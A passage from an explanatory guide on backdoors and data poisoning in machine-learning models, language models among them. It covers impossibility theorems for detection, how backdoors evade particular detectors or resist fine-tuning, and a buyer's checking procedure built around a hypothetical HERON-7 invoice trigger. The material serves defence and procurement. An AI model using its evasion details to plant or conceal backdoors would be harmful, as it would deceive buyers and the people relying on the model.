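The proofs are hard to extend to the models that buyers use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 result needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, because this defines exactly what a clean network looks like. Nobody has an equivalent description of the weights that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a backdoor in modern networks that weight-based defences failed to stop in experiments, but calls its claim of undetectability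 conjectural.

Other researchers have used *indistinguishability obfuscation* to extend the white-box result to language models. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled copy came from, but it is still far too slow for practical use. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the proof also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary models don't.

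Bogdanov and colleagues proved their own result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, so a heavily altered picture could pass for the original. The theorem limits the *total variation distance* between clean and backdoored models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training procedures give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is d and both kinds of model are equally likely, no detector can be right more than 1/2 + d/2 of the time, even with unlimited computing power.

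The distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring some slower-growing factors. If the first layer compresses a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), √(100/1,000,000) is 0.01, so the best possible detector would be right about 50.5% of the time.

Such a strong result is possible because clean models of this type also give almost the same output for some pairs of very different inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can feasibly find these pairs, but a dishonest trainer can arrange to know some in advance. A tester would have to detect that the trainer knows them, and the weights contain almost no evidence of this.

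| Theorem | Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Outputs | One-way functions exist |
| The same paper, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | Weights, training data and random numbers | Lattice problems are hard |
| The same paper, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Weights, training data and random numbers | Sparse PCA is hard |
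| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | All the weights | None for undetectability; lattice problems must be hard to stop others finding such pairs |

### Why no detector works against every attack

The cryptographic theorems assume that the attacker controls training. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who can only replace some of the training data, after which training proceeds normally. The tester receives the model and some clean examples and has to decide whether the training data was clean or poisoned. Both are equally likely, so guessing is right half the time.

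Pichler and colleagues also considered an easier case, in which the tester has the whole training set and knows exactly how likely every clean example is. They proved that even this tester has no universal detector if there are infinitely many possible examples. For every detector, there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than guessing. A tester who has only the model has less information, so cannot do better.

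If the number of possible examples is finite, a universal detector needs a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned pictures from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of those pictures. Each poisoned picture could also have been a clean one, so the main clue is that some pictures repeat more often than they would in clean data. The tester may see no repeats until the size of the training set is about the square root of the number of pictures in the secret group.

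Pichler and colleagues calculated how much training data a detector would need to keep its error rate to 10%. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, it would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For a table of heart-disease records, it would need more than 100,000. The amount needed was achievable only for very small tables.

The theorem requires poisoned examples to follow a different distribution from clean ones, but it doesn't require them to do harm, so it also covers unusual data that has no effect on the model and that a buyer doesn't need to detect. To show that an attack can be both harmful and hidden, Pichler and colleagues built a small example with 150 points, half of them poisoned. The poison changed the classifier's decisions but not the one quantity that the detector measured. The attacker had designed the poison for that detector, and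 a test of another quantity might have caught it.

Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, but conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack. For example, BAIT assumes a nearly fixed response, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. A buyer can ask the vendor of a general-purpose scanner which assumptions the scanner makes, and should be suspicious if the vendor says it makes none.

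### Task distance

Researchers in the TrojAI programme tried to measure what makes some backdoors harder to detect than others. They defined *task distance* as the total variation distance between the ordinary task, meaning the usual mix of inputs and correct outputs, and the task that a backdoored model has in effect learned. They argued that a backdoor is harder to detect when this distance is small.

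Let T be the share of triggered inputs in the backdoored task and R their share in ordinary data. If T is greater than R, the bound implies that the distance lies between T − R and T. It is close to T − R if the model behaves almost normally on triggered inputs, and close to T if it behaves completely differently on them.

HERON-7 never appears on ordinary invoices, so R is zero and the distance equals T. If triggered invoices make up 0.3% of the backdoored task, the distance is 0.3%. Suppose instead the trigger is the name of a real supplier, which appears on 1% of ordinary invoices and 1.2% of those in the backdoored task. If the backdoor changes only a few decisions about that supplier, the distance could be as low as 0.2%, even though the trigger is four times as common as HERON-7.

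Real backdoors also have side effects that increase the distance. Words that resemble the trigger may activate the backdoor, and the model may make unusual mistakes on inputs without the trigger, which gives a tester more to find. A backdoor leaves much less evidence if its trigger is precise and looks ordinary, and if it only slightly changes a plausible answer.

The bound describes how far apart the tasks are, but doesn't show how often a particular detector will succeed. A buyer also can't calculate the distance for a delivered model without knowing the trigger. The bound is more useful for designing tests, because a detector will look better than it is if all the test models have rare trigger words and dramatic responses.

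### A defender who sees the trigger

The 2022 theorems concern a tester who has to judge a model without being shown a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model from an agreed class of models, along with the distribution of its inputs.
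2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the clean model on the trigger, and the two may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole model. A class is *defendable* if the defender can win almost every time, whatever the attacker does. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it after seeing both models could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike.

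Whether a class is defendable depends on its flexibility, which the *VC dimension* measures. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, one class contains all the rules that query invoices above some limit and pay the rest. For any one invoice, some of these rules query it and others pay it, but no rule queries an invoice for £100 and pays one for £200. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

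Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000, the defender can do this only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in 1,000. Backdoors that affect fewer inputs are therefore easier to defend against in this game, but harder to find with an acceptance test.

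To check a suspicious input, the defender uses the suspect model to label random inputs, trains a new model on them, and runs the new model on the suspicious input. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has only about an 18% chance of including an affected one, so the new model will usually learn the clean behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the new models give a different output from the suspect model. A very flexible class of models needs larger samples, which are more likely to include affected inputs.

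For a general class, the learning method in this proof can take far too long to run. But if an efficient method can learn the class, an efficient defence also exists. Circuits are networks of the simple logical operations that computers use. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all such networks either. But Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof.

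A defender can sometimes do better by examining how a model reaches its answer. A *decision tree* asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the answer at the end of the branch it follows. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given branch that is 20 questions long, so in a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about 0.1% of random inputs end on branches that long or longer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long branch, so the defender can raise an alarm when an input reaches one. Nobody has an equally simple check for large neural networks.

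### How far the proofs reach

Impossibility theorems show that some backdoors can evade every efficient test, but they don't show that the backdoors attackers use will do so. HERON-7 has no cryptographic protection. Many of the backdoors planted in earlier experiments were just as simple, and detectors caught most of them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned examples. They must teach the model a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If no efficient program can learn the rule from examples, the model can't either, and the attack fails. If the model can learn it, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training.

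Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which a buyer rarely has before deployment. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

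Attackers can defeat a particular detector without cryptography. For example, training a model to hide its trigger defeated Khilar's method. A detector's success on known backdoors is therefore good evidence only that it will catch similar ones. Some backdoors stay inactive until the buyer adapts the model. A scan on receipt can miss these, so the buyer has to test again after adapting the model.

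### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might try to remove any backdoor without first checking for one, and further training is an obvious way to do this. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a supplier can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under *gradient descent*, the usual training method. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that it hadn't changed.

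They also analysed *smoothing*, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This can neutralise triggers that change the input much less than the noise does, if the correct answers don't vary sharply between similar inputs. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer adds can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

Smoothing also fails if the attacker corrupts the answers to all the inputs around a chosen one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that avoids this by asking the model about random inputs elsewhere. The idea comes from a way to correct faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 47 + 38, the user picks a random number, such as 71, and asks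 the program for 47 + 71 and 38 − 71. The answers are 18 and 67, which the program then adds to get 85. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. It doesn't matter if the program's answer to 47 + 38 is wrong, because the user never asks that question.

The 2024 method does something similar for models whose correct answers follow a *linear* formula, a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. To get an answer for a suspicious input, the buyer picks two random inputs on a straight line with it and runs the model on those instead. If the answers are 16 at three units from the suspicious input and 20 at five units, they rise by two per unit, so the answer for the suspicious input should be 10. The buyer repeats this with other pairs and takes the median result. Each random input, on its own, follows the ordinary distribution, so the attacker can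 corrupt only a few of the answers without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

The buyer doesn't need the weights or a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor, but the proof does have conditions:

- The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs. The buyer can check this with a sample of correctly labelled examples.
- The correct answers must be close to a linear formula. Other versions of the method cover polynomials and some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.
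- Ordinary inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.

The basic linear method also magnifies small errors. For a model with 50 input numbers, the method can guarantee an answer within £10 only if the model is accurate to within one penny on most ordinary inputs. An improved version magnifies errors less if the errors in the real data are random and not malicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems. A buyer with a simple linear task could often fit the formula without a supplier. The method would be more valuable for a language model, but nobody has shown that correct answers to open-ended prompts have the mathematical structure these proofs require.

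## How can the checks be combined when a delivery arrives?

Suppose the invoice company orders a new system from a specialist firm. The firm fine-tunes a public language model with eight billion parameters on 100,000 labelled invoices, then delivers the complete model and the data. For each invoice, the model answers "pay" or "query". No single test catches every kind of poison, so the company needs several, and it has to decide what to do if the results conflict.

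### What to ask for before delivery

The company has the most influence before it signs the contract. It should ask for:

- the exact name, version and hash of the base model
- the weights in a format that can't run code, with any LoRA adapter as a separate file
- the fine-tuning data exactly as the training program read it, with a record of who labelled it and which model generated any synthetic examples
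- the training settings, including the layers trained, the learning rate and the system prompt
- a signed manifest that covers every file, including templates and configuration files
- the supplier's own test results, and a written statement that it knows of no compromised data in the delivery

The NSA guidance recommends a formal certificate of this last kind. The certificate covers only compromises the supplier knows about, so an honest supplier could sign one for the HERON-7 data.

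The base model's identity matters because an attacker can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name. Reese and colleagues designed TrojAI with this attack in mind. A supplier could unknowingly fine-tune such a copy, so the company should download the base model from its original developer instead of accepting the supplier's copy.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that contracts with AI suppliers include audit rights. It would also make sense to agree in advance what happens if a test raises an alarm that nobody can explain. Otherwise the supplier can argue that a detector's score doesn't prove a fault, and the company may have to pay for a model it doesn't trust enough to use.

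### The order of the checks

The checks that take the least effort should come first, because if the delivery fails one, the others may be unnecessary. Some checks also have to come before a particular step. For example, the company needs to inspect the file format before opening the model, and search the data before training on them.

| Step | Check | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hashes, signature and file formats | The manifest and the supplier's public key |
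| 2 | Network definition and any accompanying code | The published architecture |
| 3 | Duplicates, word counts and doubtful labels in the data | Some of the company's own invoices |
| 4 | Acceptance test, and pairs of invoices that differ in one feature | Private invoices with trusted labels |
| 5 | Weights, activations and outputs compared with the base model | The base model |
| 6 | Gradient test of the data, such as GradSentry | The base model and a graphics processor |
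| 7 | Search for a trigger or a fixed response, such as BAIT or Microsoft's scanner | A graphics processor |
| 8 | A second fine-tuning run by the company itself | The base model, the data, the settings and enough computing power to train |

The company should do all of this on an isolated computer. Even the later steps are quick enough to run on a single delivery. GradSentry would take about 33 to 83 minutes for 100,000 invoices, and BAIT would probably take less than an hour. The order of the steps matters more to someone who screens thousands of models.

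Now suppose the data contain the dubious HERON-7 invoices labelled "pay". The files pass step 1, but the word counts in step 3 turn up HERON-7. The acceptance test and BAIT find nothing wrong.

If the supplier had withheld the data, the company would have had to choose the right test inputs by luck or pick out signs of HERON-7 in the weights from those of ordinary invoice words. The fine-tuning data are therefore probably the most useful item on the list. But a dishonest supplier could leave the poisoned invoices out of the copy it delivers, and then no test of the data would find them.

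In step 8, the company fine-tunes the base model on the delivered data, using the supplier's settings, and compares the resulting copy with the delivered model. If the delivered model approves certain invoices that the copy queries, the data may not explain the difference. Two untampered training runs also disagree on some invoices, so the company should train two or three copies to learn how much disagreement is normal. The copies are better reference models than the base model because they have had the same ordinary fine-tuning.

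The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a similar approach called *reproducible builds*, in which the developer supplies the components and instructions and the user builds the final model. Once the company has its own copy that works well, it may prefer to deploy that copy instead of the delivered weights. This removes any backdoor that exists only in the delivered weights, but any poison in the base model or the data would remain.

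### What a second test adds

Suppose one test misses 20% of poisoned models and another misses 30%. If the company investigates whenever either test flags a model, a poisoned model gets through only when both miss it. If the misses are independent, that happens to 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of poisoned models. If the second test misses every model that the first one misses, the figure is 20%, the same as with the first test alone. If the second test misses half of the models that the first one misses, the figure is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

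False alarms add up at the same time. The table assumes that the two tests wrongly flag 5% and 4% of clean models.

| Rule | Poisoned models missed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either test flags | 6% if independent, 0% to 20% otherwise | 8.8% if independent, 5% to 9% otherwise |
| Alarm only if both tests flag | 44% if independent, 30% to 50% otherwise | 0.2% if independent, 0% to 4% otherwise |

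With five independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 5%, about 23% of clean models would set off at least one alarm.

Reese and colleagues suggest that future defences could combine less accurate methods that need little computation with accurate ones that need more. If a buyer runs the accurate test only on models that the less accurate one has flagged, the lower row of the table applies, and any tampered model that the first test misses goes undetected. A platform that scans thousands of uploads may have to accept this, but the invoice company has only one model and can run both tests regardless of the first result.

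Real detectors' misses are unlikely to be independent. In nine TrojAI rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. These correlations don't give the joint miss rate directly, because detectors also agree on models that they both judge correctly, and because each team had entered several similar versions of its own detector. Still, multiplying the detectors' miss rates will probably underestimate how often they all miss.

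The TrojAI evaluators also used two statistical methods to train programs that combine the detectors' scores into one verdict. In all nine rounds, at least one combination beat the best single detector on the models used to train the combinations, but on withheld models this happened in only five rounds. In the round on question-answering models, the better combination's cross-entropy, where lower is better, rose from 0.253 on the training models to 0.483 on withheld models, while the best single detector scored 0.399. The evaluators blame overfitting, meaning the combinations had learned peculiarities of the models they were trained on.

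Using detectors from different teams helped more than using a larger number of detectors. In a separate analysis of one image-classification round, a combination of five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.149 on withheld models, almost the same as the 0.148 for all 17 available detectors. Combinations restricted to one team's detectors did worse by about 0.08 to 0.23 on average. The evaluators had 288 labelled models for learning how to combine the scores, but the invoice company has none, so it needs a simple rule, such as investigating every flag.

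The company should also choose tests that fail for different reasons. Searches for repeated phrases, BAIT and Microsoft's scanner all work best when the attacker uses a fixed string, so a fourth tool of the same kind would add little. It would gain more by comparing pairs of invoices that differ in one feature, or by comparing the model with its own fine-tuned copy.

### Responding to a flag

A flag is a reason to look for the suspected behaviour, but it isn't yet a finding. Most flags will be false if few deliveries are poisoned.

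When a test finds a candidate trigger, the company can check it with a small experiment. It takes 200 dubious invoices that weren't used in the search and runs each one three times: unchanged, with HERON-7 added, and with another invented reference, such as PLOVER-4, added. If the model approves six of the unchanged invoices, 190 of those with HERON-7 and seven of those with PLOVER-4, HERON-7 is a working trigger. If PLOVER-4 has nearly the same effect as HERON-7, the model probably reacts to any unfamiliar reference, which looks more like a natural backdoor. In either case the model approves invoices it should query, so the company can refuse to deploy it without establishing anyone's intentions.

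Weight analysis may flag a model without identifying a candidate trigger, and then the company needs an explanation from the supplier. The cause may be harmless, like the lower learning rate behind Khilar's two false alarms. The company should ask for training records before it reveals which string or behaviour it suspects, in case the person who answers planted the backdoor.

If no explanation for the flag arrives, the decision depends on what the model will be allowed to do. The company could use a model that only sorts invoices for a clerk who reads every one, and keep the flag on file. It should reject a model that can release payments by itself.

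The NSA guidance says that suspicious data should not be stored. The company should follow this advice for its training database. However, it should keep one sealed copy of the delivery, with its hash, on an isolated system because an investigator will need the evidence.

Since the company has the data and the base model, its best remedy is to remove the poisoned invoices, fine-tune the base model again and repeat the tests. Repairing the delivered weights is mainly for buyers who can't do this.

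### How well repair works

Most repair methods change the model's weights. A buyer can fine-tune the model on trusted data, or prune it by removing neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. A method from TrojAI called *selective amnesia* first retrains the model on trusted inputs with random labels, until the model has lost both its ordinary task and the backdoor. The method then restores the ordinary task by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labeled inputs.

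A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by damaging the model. TrojAI's *fidelity* score combines the two:

fidelity = (attack success rate before − attack success rate after) / attack success rate before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair cuts the success rate of HERON-7 from 95% to 19% and the model's accuracy on ordinary invoices from 96% to 90%. The first fraction is 0.8 and the second is about 0.94, so the fidelity, their product, is 0.75. A perfect repair would score 1. For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For clean models, it set the first fraction to 1 so that fidelity measured only damage to the model.

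The best entry on the December 2024 language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues print had a fidelity of 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average after its repairs. An entry named "trojai-example", presumably the organisers' sample program, was not far behind at 0.45. The entry that weakened the backdoors most cut their average success rate to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 0.25 on MMLU, the same as guessing among four answers.

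Repair worked better on image classifiers. The best method the report describes corrects a model's activations while it runs, and it scored 0.97 in one of the report's tables but 0.94 in the text. It had learned from 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and a buyer would seldom have such a collection. Simple pruning scored 0.52 on the same task, which matched the best language-model entry but was reached in a very different way. Pruning reduced the attack success rate to 24% but left clean models only 51% accurate. A buyer who is offered a repaired model should therefore ask for both the attack success rate and the accuracy.

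Scanning a repaired model again may not reveal what is left of the backdoor. Four TrojAI detectors ranked language models perfectly when every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Nobody had repaired those 12 models, but a partial repair also leaves a weaker backdoor. The tester should therefore try the known trigger and its variations on the repaired model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

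### What to record, and when to test again

For each test, the company should record the file hashes, the tool's version and settings, the threshold, the raw score and whether the scan finished. Recording only "passed" is not enough, because a score of 0.89 that passed under a threshold of 0.9 might fail under a better threshold found a year later. The record should also include the system prompt, the test inputs and the name of the person who accepted the model.

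The web edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance (2025), last updated in March 2026, recommends keeping a registry of model versions that have passed verification and testing, and testing each new version before approving it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | Checks of the new data, the acceptance test, the trigger search, and a comparison with the version before fine-tuning |
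| Merging with another model or an adapter | Origin checks on each part, then all the model tests on the merged result |
| Quantisation or other compression | The conversion itself, if the records allow it, then the acceptance test and a comparison with the uncompressed model |
| An update from the supplier | Everything, with the approved version as an extra reference model |

The company's own fine-tuning is on the list because it can activate a dormant backdoor. When an update arrives, the approved version is a convenient reference model, but comparing the two won't reveal a backdoor they share.

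The NSA guidance calls for verification every time new data or user feedback enters a model. It also describes keeping approved data in a cryptographically signed database and verifying the database's certificate at the start of each run, immediately before training. If the check fails, the company stops the run and audits the whole database.

When a new detector becomes available, the company can run it on an old model in an afternoon if it has kept the delivered files.

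### If the buyer has only API access

A customer who can reach the model only through an API can still run the acceptance test, test pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and, on some APIs, run BAIT. Most of the other checks need the files.

The customer also has to watch for changes to the model behind the connection. It can ask the supplier to fix the version and give notice of updates, then check by sending the same private set of 500 invoices every week. A jump from 10 errors to 30 is unlikely to be due to chance. A new backdoor with a rare trigger would not affect these invoices, so the weekly test is better at detecting a replaced model than a poisoned one.

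Another option that doesn't need the weights is to compare the outputs of several models on the same problem. The NSA and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend these *ensemble methods*. The invoice company could send each invoice to models from two suppliers and pass every disagreement to a clerk. An invoice with HERON-7 would probably fool only one of them. The protection disappears if both suppliers bought data from the same contractor or started from the same poisoned base model. Using two models also costs about twice as much per invoice, and the Australian agency accepts that ensembles may not be practical where the risk is low.

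Whatever the tests find, the customer can limit the damage by letting the model approve only small payments without a person's agreement.

### What official guidance and the law require

The invoice company might hope that a government has already decided which tests are sufficient. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Tests for poisoning | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI data security guidance from the NSA and its partners, May 2025 | Verification of datasets before use, and anomaly detection before training | None |
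| Australian-led supply-chain guidance, October 2025 | Initial tests, continued monitoring and periodic comparison with expected results | None |
| The same guidance, as updated in March 2026 | Also quarantine and automated scans of outside data for poison, and tests of each new model version | None |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Model testing as a general stage of development | None |
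| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Measures to detect data and model poisoning, "where appropriate" | None |

The NSA guidance is the most detailed on data. It says little about testing a finished model for backdoors and instead advises buyers to get assurances from the model's developer. Ideally, developers should describe how they filtered their training data and provide evidence that the filtering worked. Buyers should review those claims before they accept the model.

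The Australian-led guidance covers models more fully. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-released the current edition. The guidance mentions model scanners but warns that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work, and tells users to assess a tool themselves before relying on it. It also warns that a comparison with historical results is invalid if somebody has poisoned those results too.

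NIST mostly provides a common structure. The NSA guidance follows the six stages of an AI system's life in NIST's framework, and the Australian guidance links the data and model attacks it describes to codes in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A buyer can use the same codes in a contract to specify which attacks the supplier has to address. NIST also ran the TrojAI tests, which ranked detectors but did not approve any model for use.

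Only the EU text is law. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data or pre-trained components. The Act's introductory text, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these systems the task of taking suitable security measures. A company that has a high-risk system built and puts it into service under its own name generally counts as the provider, even if it bought the model. Sorting invoices would not normally be high-risk, but assessing a person's credit can be.

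These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. The words "where appropriate" leave the provider to judge which tests its system needs, and its test records would be the obvious evidence for that judgement.
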